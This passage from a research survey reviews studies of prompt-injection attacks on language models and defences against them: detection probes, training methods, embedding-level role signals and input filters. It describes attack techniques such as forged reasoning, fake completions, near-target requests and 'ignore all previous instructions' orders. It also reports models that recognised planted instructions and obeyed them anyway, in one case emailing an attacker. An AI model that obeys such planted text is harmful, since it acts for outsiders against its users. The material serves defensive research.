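- The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an Anthropic tool that translates activations into words the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey trained a classifier on its output, including how highly it ranked words such as "injection" and "fraud".

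The experiment used two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, with 2,000 attacks on each and 1,000 harmless documents. Every input had the same layout, a user message with a labelled task and a block of external content. GPT-5.6-luna judged whether each response followed the planted instruction. The attacks succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma. No detector was trained on these outcomes. The table gives the AUROC for separating successful attacks from the harmless documents, and for separating failed attacks from the same documents.

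| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Attention Tracker, the exposure probe and the role probe were better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones on both models, while PIShield and the J-lens were better at detecting failed ones. On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield had almost the same AUROC over all the attacks (0.794 and 0.793), even though they were good at detecting different ones.

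Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can represent an instruction as suspicious without letting it shape the response, and can also let an instruction shape the response without representing it as suspicious. In one failed attack on Qwen, some meeting notes contained an order to ignore all previous instructions and enter an unrestricted mode. Such an order is easy to distinguish from meeting notes and easy to refuse. In one successful attack, an internal note in a support ticket contained a request for administrator addresses instead of a normal summary. Such a note resembles the surrounding text, so it may leave a weaker trace of an attack while influencing the answer more.

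The successful and failed attacks were different texts, however, and may have differed in length, wording or type. Some of the successful attacks (41% on Gemma but only 7% on Qwen) had failed at first, and Gupta and Tembey strengthened them by adding a sentence that called the planted instruction the controlling request. Attention Tracker's gap between successful and failed attacks was similar on both models, so the added sentence is unlikely to be the main reason for it.

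The adaptations also limit what the scores show about each method. The exposure probe was trained on agents' tool calls over many turns but was applied here to single prompts. The J-lens score used the first 20 tokens of the response, when the model might already have been refusing, which could have made failed attacks easier to detect. The role probe measured Systemness instead of Userness, and the planted text was inside a real user message, so the probe's results don't test whether a model mistakes a tool result for the user's words.

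Earlier evidence for Attention Tracker mostly compared whole attack templates. This comparison looks at individual attacks, and the successful ones drew more attention away from the user's task than the failed ones did. It doesn't show whether the shift in attention caused the model to follow the planted instruction or resulted from its choice of task.

### Presence and obedience

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, tested more directly whether detecting an attack and predicting its success require different information. They recorded how each attention head divided its attention between the instruction and the data, and trained two probes on these measurements. One predicted whether the data contained a planted instruction. The other, trained only on attacks, predicted whether the model would follow them.

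According to Gupta and Tembey, the first probe detected attacks with an AUROC of 1.000 across six open models, but its score had an AUROC of only 0.707 for predicting which attacks would succeed. The second probe averaged 0.953 on that task. Since both probes used the same measurements, the difference must come from what they learned to predict. The attacks in this study were easy to detect, and Attention Tracker also scored 1.000 on them.

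Qin and colleagues also found that the two probes' weights were nearly orthogonal, and inferred that awareness of an injection and obedience to it are distinct internal phenomena. This is weaker evidence. On Qwen3-8B, the first probe used about 10 of the model's 1,152 heads and the second used 100 to 300. Two random selections of these sizes would share only about one to three heads, so their weights would be close to orthogonal anyway.

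### Naming the risk and acting anyway

Dong and colleagues trained their exposure probes on agents in AgentDojo. They labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained a planted instruction, regardless of what the agent did next. The probes' input was the model's activations just before it began its response. On eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on types of task, attack and system prompt that were not in the training data.

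The researchers then examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received a planted instruction and the probe had flagged it. GPT-5.4 read the model's reasoning and tool call for each turn and assigned one of three labels.

| What the model did in that turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the risk but took no effective defensive action | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not discuss the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
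| Judged the instruction illegitimate and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

Qwen3-8B mentioned the risk in more than two thirds of these turns but usually failed to act on it. Safe turns of the third kind predicted the attack's eventual failure with 92.9% precision and 47.8% recall. These figures imply that the attack eventually succeeded after about seven in ten of the other turns.

The 47.0% doesn't show how often the model knowingly obeyed an attacker. GPT-5.4 could count reasoning as recognising the risk even if the reasoning only noted a conflict with the original task. Several attacks claimed to be messages from the user asking for another job first, so a model could notice the conflict and still believe that the user had sent both requests. The label also covered actions that only prepared for the attacker's task. All the turns came from one small model in the settings where attacks worked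 best.

In some of the 196 turns without any discussion, the model may have recognised the planted instruction without writing that down. Gupta and Tembey describe a case in which the J-lens showed that Claude Opus 4.5 had internally flagged some search results as a prompt injection, although its output never mentioned this.

To test what a model could report if asked, Dong and colleagues inserted a multiple-choice question at the start of its reasoning and compared the probabilities of the two answers. On Qwen3-8B, this comparison predicted exposure with an AUROC of 0.947 when the question asked whether a tool output contained "a directive about how I should respond". The model therefore had the information, but it may have been able to access it only because the question acted as a cue.

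The team also tested whether adding an explicit statement to the model's reasoning would change its actions. When the probe detected exposure, the software began the reasoning with a short statement that the model had just seen untrusted content and must not carry out tasks from it. The success rate of the hardest attacks fell from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero for Qwen3.5-27B.

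This shows that reasoning about the source can control what the model does. It doesn't show that the model had recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway, because the passage supplied both the fact that the text was untrusted and the decision not to obey. Adding the passage at every turn lowered the success rate for Qwen3-8B to 3.6%, almost as low as with the probe, so the probe wasn't essential to stopping the attacks. Its main benefit was that the passage interrupted fewer harmless tasks.

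A few attacks succeeded despite the passage. In one, the user had asked for the best French restaurant in Paris that opened on Sundays. The model's reasoning contained the right rule, the relevant facts and the right answer, with no plan to do anything else. The model then called the email tool anyway and sent its answer to the attacker's address.

### What else a probe might detect

A probe can get a high score without detecting what its designers intended. If every attack in the training data adds a sentence to a clean document, the probe can succeed by detecting the extra length. If the planted sentence is always at the end, the probe can rely on its position. If the attacks come from one dataset and the harmless text from another, the probe may learn to tell the datasets apart. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Fomin (2026) in which probes did much worse when tested on a dataset they had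 not been trained on.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, demonstrated the problem on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots of web pages. Their probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, and the AUROC was still 0.998. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of banner apart was 0.489, about the same as guessing. The probe also separated malicious banners from blank coloured rectangles (0.990), so it seems to have learned mainly to detect a banner with writing on it.

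It may also have detected something about the content, since it separated malicious banners from harmless commands with an AUROC of 0.718. The test set had only 20 attacks, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Input length confounded the detection of attacks planted in text. Probes detected planted text in a page's code and in tool results with AUROCs of 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier given only four numbers, including how much longer the input was than its clean original, scored 1.000 on both because only the attacked inputs had any text added. In a more informative comparison, with harmless additions of roughly the same length, the probes ranked the harmless addition as more attack-like than the malicious one in 70% of cases for page code and 85% for tool results.

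Dong and colleagues did more to rule out such shortcuts, but two of the four attack templates they kept out of training repeated most of the wording of a template they had trained on. However, the probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on a mixture of two other benchmarks, which is hard to explain by wording from AgentDojo. One of these benchmarks, AgentDyn, includes useful instructions from third parties, though the combined figure doesn't show how the probe scored them. A stricter test would pair each planted instruction with a harmless request of the same length, from the same sender and in the same place.

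Any shortcuts the probe uses would matter less for the 634 turns, because the probe only selected them. All of these turns did contain a planted instruction, and GPT-5.4 judged the reasoning without access to the probe's score.

### Conflicts inside Llama 3.1

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) studied a simpler conflict between undisguised instructions. In some prompts, the system message called for Llama-3.1-8B to write at least ten sentences and the user's message called for fewer than five. In others, the user's message contained both demands and attributed them to a majority and a minority of professionals, or to a chief executive and an intern. The dataset contained 120,000 such prompts.

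Zeng estimated how much the tokens of each demand raised or lowered the score of the first word of the reply, using the value vectors as well as the attention weights. When the two demands pushed the score in opposite directions, Zeng counted the conflict as detected. This happened in 25.6% of the prompts with a system demand and a user demand, and in 16.4% of those with a majority demand and a minority demand. But the system's demand prevailed in only about 11% of the conflicts detected in the first group, while the majority's prevailed in about 72% of those detected in the second.

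Llama 3.1 is a 2024 model, and developers have since trained newer models to respect the hierarchy. The result still shows that two instructions can visibly compete inside a model without the model following the higher-ranking one, but not that the model recognised which one ranked higher. We would expect any two demands that call for different replies to have opposite effects on a word's score, whoever made them.

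Zeng also trained probes that used the model's activations to predict which demand it would follow, with AUROCs above 0.89. These figures may overstate how well the probes worked, because Zeng pooled the scores for three possible outcomes that were not equally common. Suppose a model follows the user in 90% of cases, the system in 5% and neither in 5%. A classifier that ignored the prompt and always gave those three probabilities would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.93. How much pooling inflated Zeng's figures depends on how often each outcome occurred.

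### Changing the activations

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. If this changes the model's behaviour, the difference that the vector represents can influence that behaviour.

Zeng subtracted the average activations for conflicts between system and user from those for conflicts between majority and minority, hoping that steering with the resulting vector would make the model follow system instructions more. In one test, the system instruction was to use fewer than five words and the user instruction was to use at least 30. Steering shortened the answer, and it did so again when Zeng swapped the instructions, even though the system instruction was now to write the longer answer. In another test, steering made the model use the word "like" more, regardless of which instruction called for that. In one case the model used it 339 times when the system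 instruction was to use it fewer than two times.

Zeng concludes that steering strengthens instruction following regardless of role. The examples also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the vector disrupted the model's writing. Strong steering made the text repetitive or ungrammatical, and a random vector shortened some answers too. Under either explanation, steering did not control whose instruction the model followed.

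Zeng compares this with earlier work by Guardieiro and colleagues (2025), who increased the attention on every token of an instruction in a model's middle layers. The model then followed the instruction more reliably, which is evidence that attention helps cause models to follow instructions. But someone has to specify which instruction to boost, so the method doesn't test whether the model can tell who wrote it. Boosting a planted instruction would presumably make the model more likely to follow it.

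*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* showed that Userness predicts whether an attack succeeds, but not that changing Userness changes the outcome. An informal replication in 2026 tried to change the perceived role by steering along the direction that a role probe had learned, and then along the average difference between forged reasoning and a reworded version of it. Neither changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount.

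This null result doesn't count for much against the role-confusion account. The replicator thought the steering was too weak to settle the question, and a direction that predicts a role well may be only a by-product of whatever the model uses. One of the original researchers made the same point in reply and added that their own early successes with steering had not proved robust.

A later informal experiment obtained a large effect with a different vector. It reused the earlier test in which gpt-oss-20b summarised a web page containing a planted command. A line before the command labelled it as the user's in one version of the page and as a tool's in the other. The experimenters averaged the activations of the command's own tokens in each version and took the difference. Adding this difference to the tool-labelled command raised the attack's success rate from almost zero to nearly 80%. Subtracting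 it from the user-labelled command lowered the rate to almost zero. They ran 50 attempts at each strength of the vector. A random vector, tested in 20 attempts as a control, did not have the same effect.

This is the most direct evidence that some part of what a user label adds to a command makes this model obey it. It is less certain what that part represents. The labels may have marked whether the command was a new request or quoted data, regardless of who wrote it. A vector that meant "act on this" would raise both Userness and the success rate, even if the model did not represent who wrote the command. The random vector can't rule this out. A better control would be a vector made from the user's own messages, by subtracting text the user had only quoted from requests the user wanted carried out. If that vector worked equally well, perceived authorship would not be needed to explain the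 result.

The result may not hold for other models, since Russinovich found that the role signal affected obedience in one model but not in another.

### Which failures fit which explanation?

Forged reasoning is the clearest case of misidentification. In an experiment from the role-confusion work, a system prompt told models to look out for fabricated messages, particularly imitations of their own reasoning. The attack's success rate stayed at 96% for gpt-oss-20b, and fell only from 97% to 92% for gpt-oss-120b and from 88% to 83% for o4-mini. The models' reasoning often mentioned the warning, but they apparently failed to recognise that it applied to the text they were reading. Claude Opus 5's obedience to forged turn markers is a similar case.

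Nothing in the restaurant task could justify sending an email, so the email about the French restaurant fits knowing compliance better, or at least a failure after recognition. Codex's answer to the hidden algebra problem does too, although Codex may have judged the extra work harmless.

Near-target attacks that work by misinforming the model fit neither explanation, because the model may correctly identify where a false statement came from and still treat it as true.

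The balance between the two failures may also vary between models. If a model's only failure is not noticing where text comes from, a reminder should stop nearly all the attacks. When Dong and colleagues attached a safety reminder to every tool result, the attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 0.1% for Qwen3.5-27B, but only from 47.2% to 18.2% for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model still often obeyed the planted text with the warning beside it, until the software wrote the refusal into the model's reasoning. A reminder may also discourage the action itself, so this comparison is only suggestive.

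Most recorded failures are harder to classify, because the labels don't separate noticing a conflict from knowing who caused it. A judge that reads a model's reasoning could also record whether the model attributes the planted request to the user, an outsider or nobody. Doing this for the 298 turns in which Qwen3-8B mentioned the risk but took no effective action would show how often it knowingly complied with an outsider.

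## Can training and marking teach a model to keep the two instructions apart?

If an assistant can't reliably tell a stranger's line from the manager's request, a defender can try to add a difference the stranger can't copy. This might be a mark on the untrusted text, a habit the model learns in training, or a signal inside the network. All three can make simple attacks much less successful. Signals inside the network are the hardest to copy, but the model still has to learn to act on them. Training can instead teach it to rely on an easier cue, such as where planted text usually appears.

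### Marking the untrusted text

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. Delimiters are special characters at the start and end of the untrusted text. Datamarking replaces every space in that text with a special character. Base64 encoding turns the text into a string of letters and digits that the model has to decode. Hines and colleagues proposed these three methods in 2024 under the name spotlighting. An application can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text as a reminder.

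Datamarking is harder to forge than delimiters, because the software marks the attacker's words along with everyone else's.

*CachePrune* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on three small open models from 2024. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on questions from the HotpotQA dataset, with instructions planted at various points in the accompanying text. The last column shows Llama 3's F1 score without an attack, which measures, on a scale of 0 to 100, how much the words in its answers overlap with those in the correct answers.

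| Defence | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi-3.5-mini | Llama 3's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0 | 25.6 | 21.7 | 16.2 |
| Delimiters | 77.2 | 17.0 | 11.4 | 17.1 |
| Datamarking | 26.2 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| Request repeated | 67.2 | 23.5 | 40.2 | 15.3 |
| Base64 | 3.1 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 4.2 |

Datamarking reduced successful attacks on all three models and barely affected the quality of Llama 3's answers. Base64 encoding stopped more attacks than datamarking on two of the models, but it made Llama 3's answers much worse, probably because the model could no longer understand the text. Delimiters made attacks on Llama 3 more successful, and repeating the request nearly doubled the attack success rate on Phi-3.5-mini. Repeating the request had protected GPT-4o well in the TopicAttack experiments, so its effect depends heavily on the model. The planted instructions came from an existing dataset,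 and an attacker who knew about the marks might succeed more often.

### Training on planted instructions

A mark protects the user only if the model gives it enough weight, which training can teach it to do. The instruction-hierarchy method of Wallace and colleagues trains a model on examples in which instructions from different levels agree or conflict. OpenAI did not share the training data for this method, so Wu, Zhang and colleagues (*Instructional Segment Embedding*, 2024) built their own version. They had GPT-4o split 10,000 prompts into system instructions, user instructions and data, then added attacks, including planted instructions and attempts to extract the system prompt, and trained a model to resist them.

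In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had reportedly trained on the hierarchy. With the planted text in a tool result, an ignore attack succeeded 1% of the time. This is a good result against a familiar attack, but they couldn't run attacks that need access to the model's internals.

StruQ, a defence from 2024, applies the same idea to open models. It separates the instruction from the data with reserved tokens. As *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes, a filter also removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developers then train the model on inputs that contain a planted instruction, with the correct response to the user's instruction as the target. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

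L = −log p(y_w | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the planted instruction, and y_w is the response the user wanted. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give that response.

StruQ stopped handwritten attacks on two models, but optimised attacks still succeeded. The strongest of these, which used the model's internals to search for an effective string, worked 27% of the time on Mistral 7B and 45% on Llama 3 8B. Without a defence, the rates were 89% and 97%.

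### SecAlign and the rejected answer

Chen and colleagues argue that StruQ's loss rewards the right response but doesn't directly penalise the response to the planted instruction. A language model can write an enormous number of responses, so making one more likely may take little probability away from another. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of responses.

In one example, the user asks for a Python function, and the data describes its task of determining whether a number is prime. The attacker extends the data with a question about whether dinosaurs exist. The preferred response, y_w, is the function, and the rejected response, y_l, is an answer about dinosaurs. Software builds these pairs by taking two examples from an ordinary training set and appending the instruction from one to the data of the other. The set already contains answers to both instructions, so nobody has to write the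 pairs by hand.

The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a common method for training models on human preferences:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

π is the probability under the model in training and π_ref is the probability under a fixed copy from before this training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model.

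Before training, both ratios are 1, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training leaves the probability of the Python function unchanged but lowers the log-probability of the dinosaur answer by 20, the expression becomes 0.1 × 20 = 2 and the loss falls to 0.13. StruQ's loss would not change, because it depends only on the function's probability. In an experiment on the older Llama 7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the rejected answers to about −140, and SecAlign to about −300.

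With SecAlign, the strongest optimised attacks succeeded 1% of the time on Mistral 7B and 8% on Llama 3 8B, and handwritten attacks never succeeded. The models answered ordinary requests about as well as before, whereas StruQ lowered Llama 3's win rate against a reference model by about 4.5 points.

In training, however, the planted instructions came from randomly chosen examples, so they rarely had anything to do with the user's task. In the main tests, they were instructions to print a fixed phrase. A model could therefore do well by ignoring any instruction that did not fit the topic, without learning to ignore instructions in the data.

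Later results are consistent with this. On-topic attacks have often succeeded against models trained this way. TopicAttack did so against SecAlign, and NTBench's near-target attacks did so against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained with an improved version of the method. But neither result shows that the models had learned to rely on topic, since both attacks also differed from the training examples in other ways. Researchers could check by training one copy of a model on unrelated planted instructions and another on related ones, then testing both copies on both kinds of instruction.

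Optimised attacks have also improved. *May I have your Attention?* reports that SecAlign resisted nearly every attack generated with GCG, but also introduces attacks that exploit a model's architecture to break this type of defence.

### A role signal on every token

With delimiters, only a few tokens carry information about the source. A planted line deep in a long email thread may be thousands of tokens from the nearest marker. Wu and colleagues suggest that the signal weakens over such distances, so their method, instructional segment embedding (ISE), adds it to every token. The model learns one vector for each of four roles: system, user, data and the model's own output. The software adds the right vector to each token's embedding:

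input vector = e_token + e_role

The attacker controls the first vector through the choice of words. The application sets the second, so even a perfect imitation of the manager's style would carry the data vector.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B with and without ISE. When the training data contained no attacks, four handwritten attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average with delimiters and 33.7% with ISE. When the data did contain attacks, both rates were below 1%. General usefulness changed by less than two points in either case. They acknowledge that ISE offers limited protection against adaptive attacks, and they tested it only on single exchanges.

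The role vector enters only at the bottom of the network, and later layers may lose it. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add a role signal at every layer instead. Their method, AIR, changes the activations x of each token at layer j to

x′ = x + s(j, k)

where k is the token's privilege level and s(j, k) is a vector that the model learns for that level and layer. Llama 3.1 8B needs about 400,000 extra parameters for this, or 0.005% of its total.

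Kariyappa and Suh trained three models on attacks, either with a loss like StruQ's or with preference pairs like SecAlign's. Whichever role signal the models used, handwritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. The table gives the success rate of GCG in percent.

| Model and training | Delimiters | ISE | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, correct answers only | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, preference pairs | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
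| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers only | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, preference pairs | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, correct answers only | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, preference pairs | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

AIR had the lowest rate in all six rows. Training on preference pairs usually helped too, even though the attacker had 200 optimisation steps against those models and only 50 against the others. The loss of usefulness was generally small. The largest was 4.2%, for Llama 3.1 8B trained on correct answers only.

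GCG's gibberish strings are a narrow test, and here they were all used to try to make the model print one word. The results don't show how well AIR would protect against a fluent request on the user's topic, or how it would perform in an agent that reads many tool results.

### Rotating the data

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) separates instructions from data by rotating the embeddings of data tokens, without learning a new vector. It divides each data token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). Instruction tokens keep their usual embeddings.

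Suppose the embedding of the word "send" is (3, 1). It stays (3, 1) in the manager's request but becomes (−1, 3) in an email. The dot product of the two vectors is 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, so their cosine similarity is zero. The same is true of every word, so even if an attacker copies the manager's wording exactly, each planted word enters the network at a right angle to the manager's version of it.

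Zverev and colleagues trained six models on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, with no attacks, and compared ASIDE with standard models that used delimiters and an explanatory prompt. ASIDE lowered the attack success rate, averaged across the models, in all four tests of instruction injection. On one benchmark, the rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for text and from 15.3% to 8.8% for code. On two sets of StruQ attacks, it fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. ASIDE and the standard models were similarly useful on most measures. ASIDE's attack success rates are much higher than SecAlign's, but SecAlign's training included attacks.

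The averages combine very different results. On one set of StruQ attacks, the rate fell from 33.4% to 9.6% for Mistral 7B but only from 44.3% to 43.7% for Llama 2 7B. On the other set, the rate for Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

ISE was hardly better than the standard models in these tests, although Wu and colleagues had found that it clearly helped even without attack training. The difference may come from the models, the training or the baselines. Zverev and colleagues' probes suggest a possible reason for ISE's weak result. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes distinguished instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer with either ISE or ASIDE. In later layers, their accuracy fell to about the standard model's level with ISE but stayed higher with ASIDE. This supports Kariyappa and Suh's suspicion that a signal added only to the input can fade, though it also suggests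 that some input signals last better than others.

A second probe measured whether the model represented a token as part of an instruction. In the standard model, this representation was active on 39% of the planted instruction's tokens, compared with 15% in the ASIDE model. To test whether the rotation itself mattered, the researchers removed it from only the planted instruction's tokens in 1,000 examples. The attack's success rate almost doubled, although the words and their position stayed the same.

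This is unusually direct evidence that a model can use a signal of where text belongs to decide whether to obey that text. Most of the role-probe results showed only that such a signal, or something correlated with it, was present.

### Removing the cue to obey

CachePrune works on a finished model and requires no further training. As a model reads its input, it stores the keys and values of each token in a cache for later use. Wang and colleagues look for the entries in these vectors that lead the model to treat text in a document as an instruction. They use eight examples with planted instructions and give each activation h a score:

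score = h × ∂L/∂h, where L = p(planted) − p(user)

Here p(planted) is the probability that the reply begins by answering the planted instruction, and p(user) is the probability that it begins by answering the user's. The derivative ∂L/∂h is the rate at which L changes as h changes. If h is 2 and the derivative is 0.03, the score is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, a rough estimate of how much that activation favours the attacker. The method needs only the first token of the reply, because the researchers found that one or two tokens often determined which instruction the model went on to answer.

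The software then sets the highest-scoring 0.5% of entries to zero throughout the untrusted text, except those that also contribute strongly to correct answers. On the HotpotQA questions in the earlier table, this lowered the attack success rate from 69.0% to 15.2% for Llama 3, from 25.6% to 5.5% for Mistral and from 21.7% to 1.8% for Phi-3.5-mini. F1 without an attack hardly changed. Sparing the useful entries mattered more when the software zeroed a larger share. At 5% on another dataset, Llama 3's F1 was 27.5 with those entries spared and 6.5 without.

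The entries seem to work against more than one kind of planted request. Entries chosen using examples with planted coding tasks lowered the success rate of ordinary text requests from 45.2% to 16.9%. Entries chosen using text requests lowered it to 9.2%, so part of the effect was specific to the type of request.

ISE, AIR, ASIDE and CachePrune all depend on the application knowing which text is untrusted. This is simple for a tool result, because the attacker's words arrive through a known channel. But even correct labels don't stop attacks that rely on false information. A model may treat an email purely as data and still repeat a false price from it.

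### What does training teach?

Some of the clearest evidence for a shortcut comes from moving the planted text. In Wu and colleagues' training examples and first set of tests, the planted instructions were at the end of the data. The researchers then wrote attacks that put text at both the beginning and the end. For the model trained on attacks with delimiters, the average success rate rose from 0.8% to 17.1%, and the rate for a bare command rose from 1.0% to 32.2%. The same kind of model without attack training was far less secure, but its average stayed at about 49%.

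Wu and colleagues conclude that the trained model may have overfitted to the attacks it had seen. With ISE, which adds a role signal to every token, the average rose only from 0.2% to 9.7%, so the signal reduced the problem but did not remove it. The new attacks also repeated the data or surrounded it with extra text, so position may not be the only cause.

The models that Edelman and colleagues trained had likewise learned to resist only the kind of attack in their training data. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (Ma, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to separate roles, which is to change the position numbers that the model receives for user instructions and external data. It also proposes extending ISE so that the role signal depends on the content of each part of the input.

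Ma and colleagues' own attack shows that models of that period were far from judging text by its source. The attack is a fake completion fitted to the conversation. The planted text confirms that the user is satisfied, introduces something that connects the conversation to the attacker's request, and then makes the request. In 1,000 dialogues with tool calls, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time against GPT-4o, 99.3% against DeepSeek-R1 and 99.4% against o3-mini. The request was only to print a word, and these models are now old, so current models may respond differently. The attack also combines a false ending with a link to the topic, and we can't tell from the overall rates how much each contributes.

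Other cues can outweigh roles even when nobody is trying to deceive the model. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models conflicting instructions in the system and user messages. The models did not reliably follow the system's instruction, even in simple conflicts over formatting, and they tended to follow certain kinds of constraint regardless of which message contained them. Attributing an instruction to an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than putting it in the system message.

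Geng and colleagues suggest that models learn these social cues from ordinary text before developers train them to respect roles. This fits Zeng's finding that Llama 3.1 favoured a majority's demand much more often than the system's. The experiments tested system and user messages rather than tool results, but an attacker can easily put a claim of authority in an email.

### Do more training attacks make a model safer?

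Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller one. The research is from *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

RL-Hammer and PISmith, two programs that learn to write successful attacks, were run on 560 pairs of user and attacker tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% of the pairs and produced 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith succeeded on 68.8% and produced 7,132. Against Llama 3.1 8B, they produced nearly the same number of working attacks, 1,671 and 1,783.

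He and colleagues then trained each model in two ways: by having it imitate the actions it had taken without an attack, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing the user's task and not the attacker's. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack and the share of 97 ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, both in percent. Each cell gives the value for RL-Hammer's collection first and PISmith's second.

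| Model and training | Strongest attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Completed before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 27.5 / 47.5 | 54.6 / 60.8 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0 / 12.5 | 49.5 / 53.6 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 25.0 / 27.5 | 29.9 / 25.8 | 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0 / 20.0 | 15.5 / 16.5 | 40.2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. But with 40 tasks, the differences amount to eight, one, one and two tasks. Only the first is large, and even that could be partly due to chance. The collections also came from different programs, so they differed in more than size. Zorz adds that the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so a rate of 47.5% is still an improvement for that model.

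It is clearer that training made the models less useful. Completion rates fell in every row, and Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer than half as many tasks after imitation training. He and colleagues suggest that such models may learn to stop or refuse whenever data contains something that sounds like a command.

They attribute the weak protection mainly to repetition. Once an attack program finds a method that works, such as claiming that the user's task is finished, it can reuse the method with different words. To measure variety, the researchers used a language model to identify the strategies in each collection and rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies explained a set of ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's did not improve after the early stages either. Both programs therefore seem to have a problem with repetition, so it is a less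 convincing explanation of why PISmith's attacks trained a weaker model.

PIPETTE gives the attack program an extra reward for strategies it has not used before, and its score on the same measure reached about 0.60. One strategy it found is to present the planted instruction as an item on the agent's own task list. PIPETTE then trains the agent to consider, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. After this training, attackers with about 250 attempts per task succeeded in 0–10% of the same 40 tasks on three models. Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before the training.

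These results are promising, but the agent learns to judge how well an action fits the task, not who asked for it. A request to email private files to a stranger clearly fails that test, but a payment of 51 instead of 50 might pass because it looks like the action the user wanted.

### Assistants in use

He and colleagues report that companies commonly train their models before release on attacks from their own automated tests. This probably helps explain why recent assistants resist unrelated requests so well. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol still followed many of NTBench's near-target requests, and forged user messages still worked against Opus 5. A developer's own tests therefore show how well a model resists look-alike instructions only if they include both kinds of attack.

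## Can filters and action checks stop planted text that resembles a real request?

An application can also defend its assistant from outside the model, by filtering emails before the assistant reads them, checking each action before it takes effect, or planning the work before the assistant receives any untrusted text. Each defence relies on some difference between planted and legitimate text, such as a sentence that clashes with the user's request or a call to a tool the task doesn't need. Attackers can often remove that difference, and it may not exist in the first place if the planted request changes only one detail of the user's task.

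### Removing sentences that don't fit

SONAR, from Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, deletes suspicious sentences from a document before the assistant reads it. It uses a natural language inference model, a small classifier that estimates whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither. For the user's instruction I and each sentence S in the document, SONAR calculates

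a = p_support(I, S) − p_contradict(I, S)

c = p_contradict(S, I)

where p_support(I, S) is the probability that I supports S, and p_contradict(I, S) is the probability that I contradicts S. A suspicious sentence has a low a and a high c. SONAR converts both numbers to z-scores, which count standard deviations from the document's average, and adds z(c) to z(−a). A sentence becomes a "seed" if its total is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average total, or if the classifier gives it at least a 50% chance of being a command. SONAR deletes the seeds, along with nearby sentences that also fit the instruction poorly or are closely linked to a seed.

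Suppose the office manager wants a summary of the thread about the move. A planted order to abandon the summary might have a 2% chance of being supported and a 72% chance of being contradicted, so its a is −0.70. The firm's sentence about the price neither supports nor contradicts a request for a summary, so its a is about 0, and a planted sentence with a false price would score about the same. SONAR uses the links between sentences only to find text connected to a seed, so the conflict between the two prices wouldn't count against either sentence.

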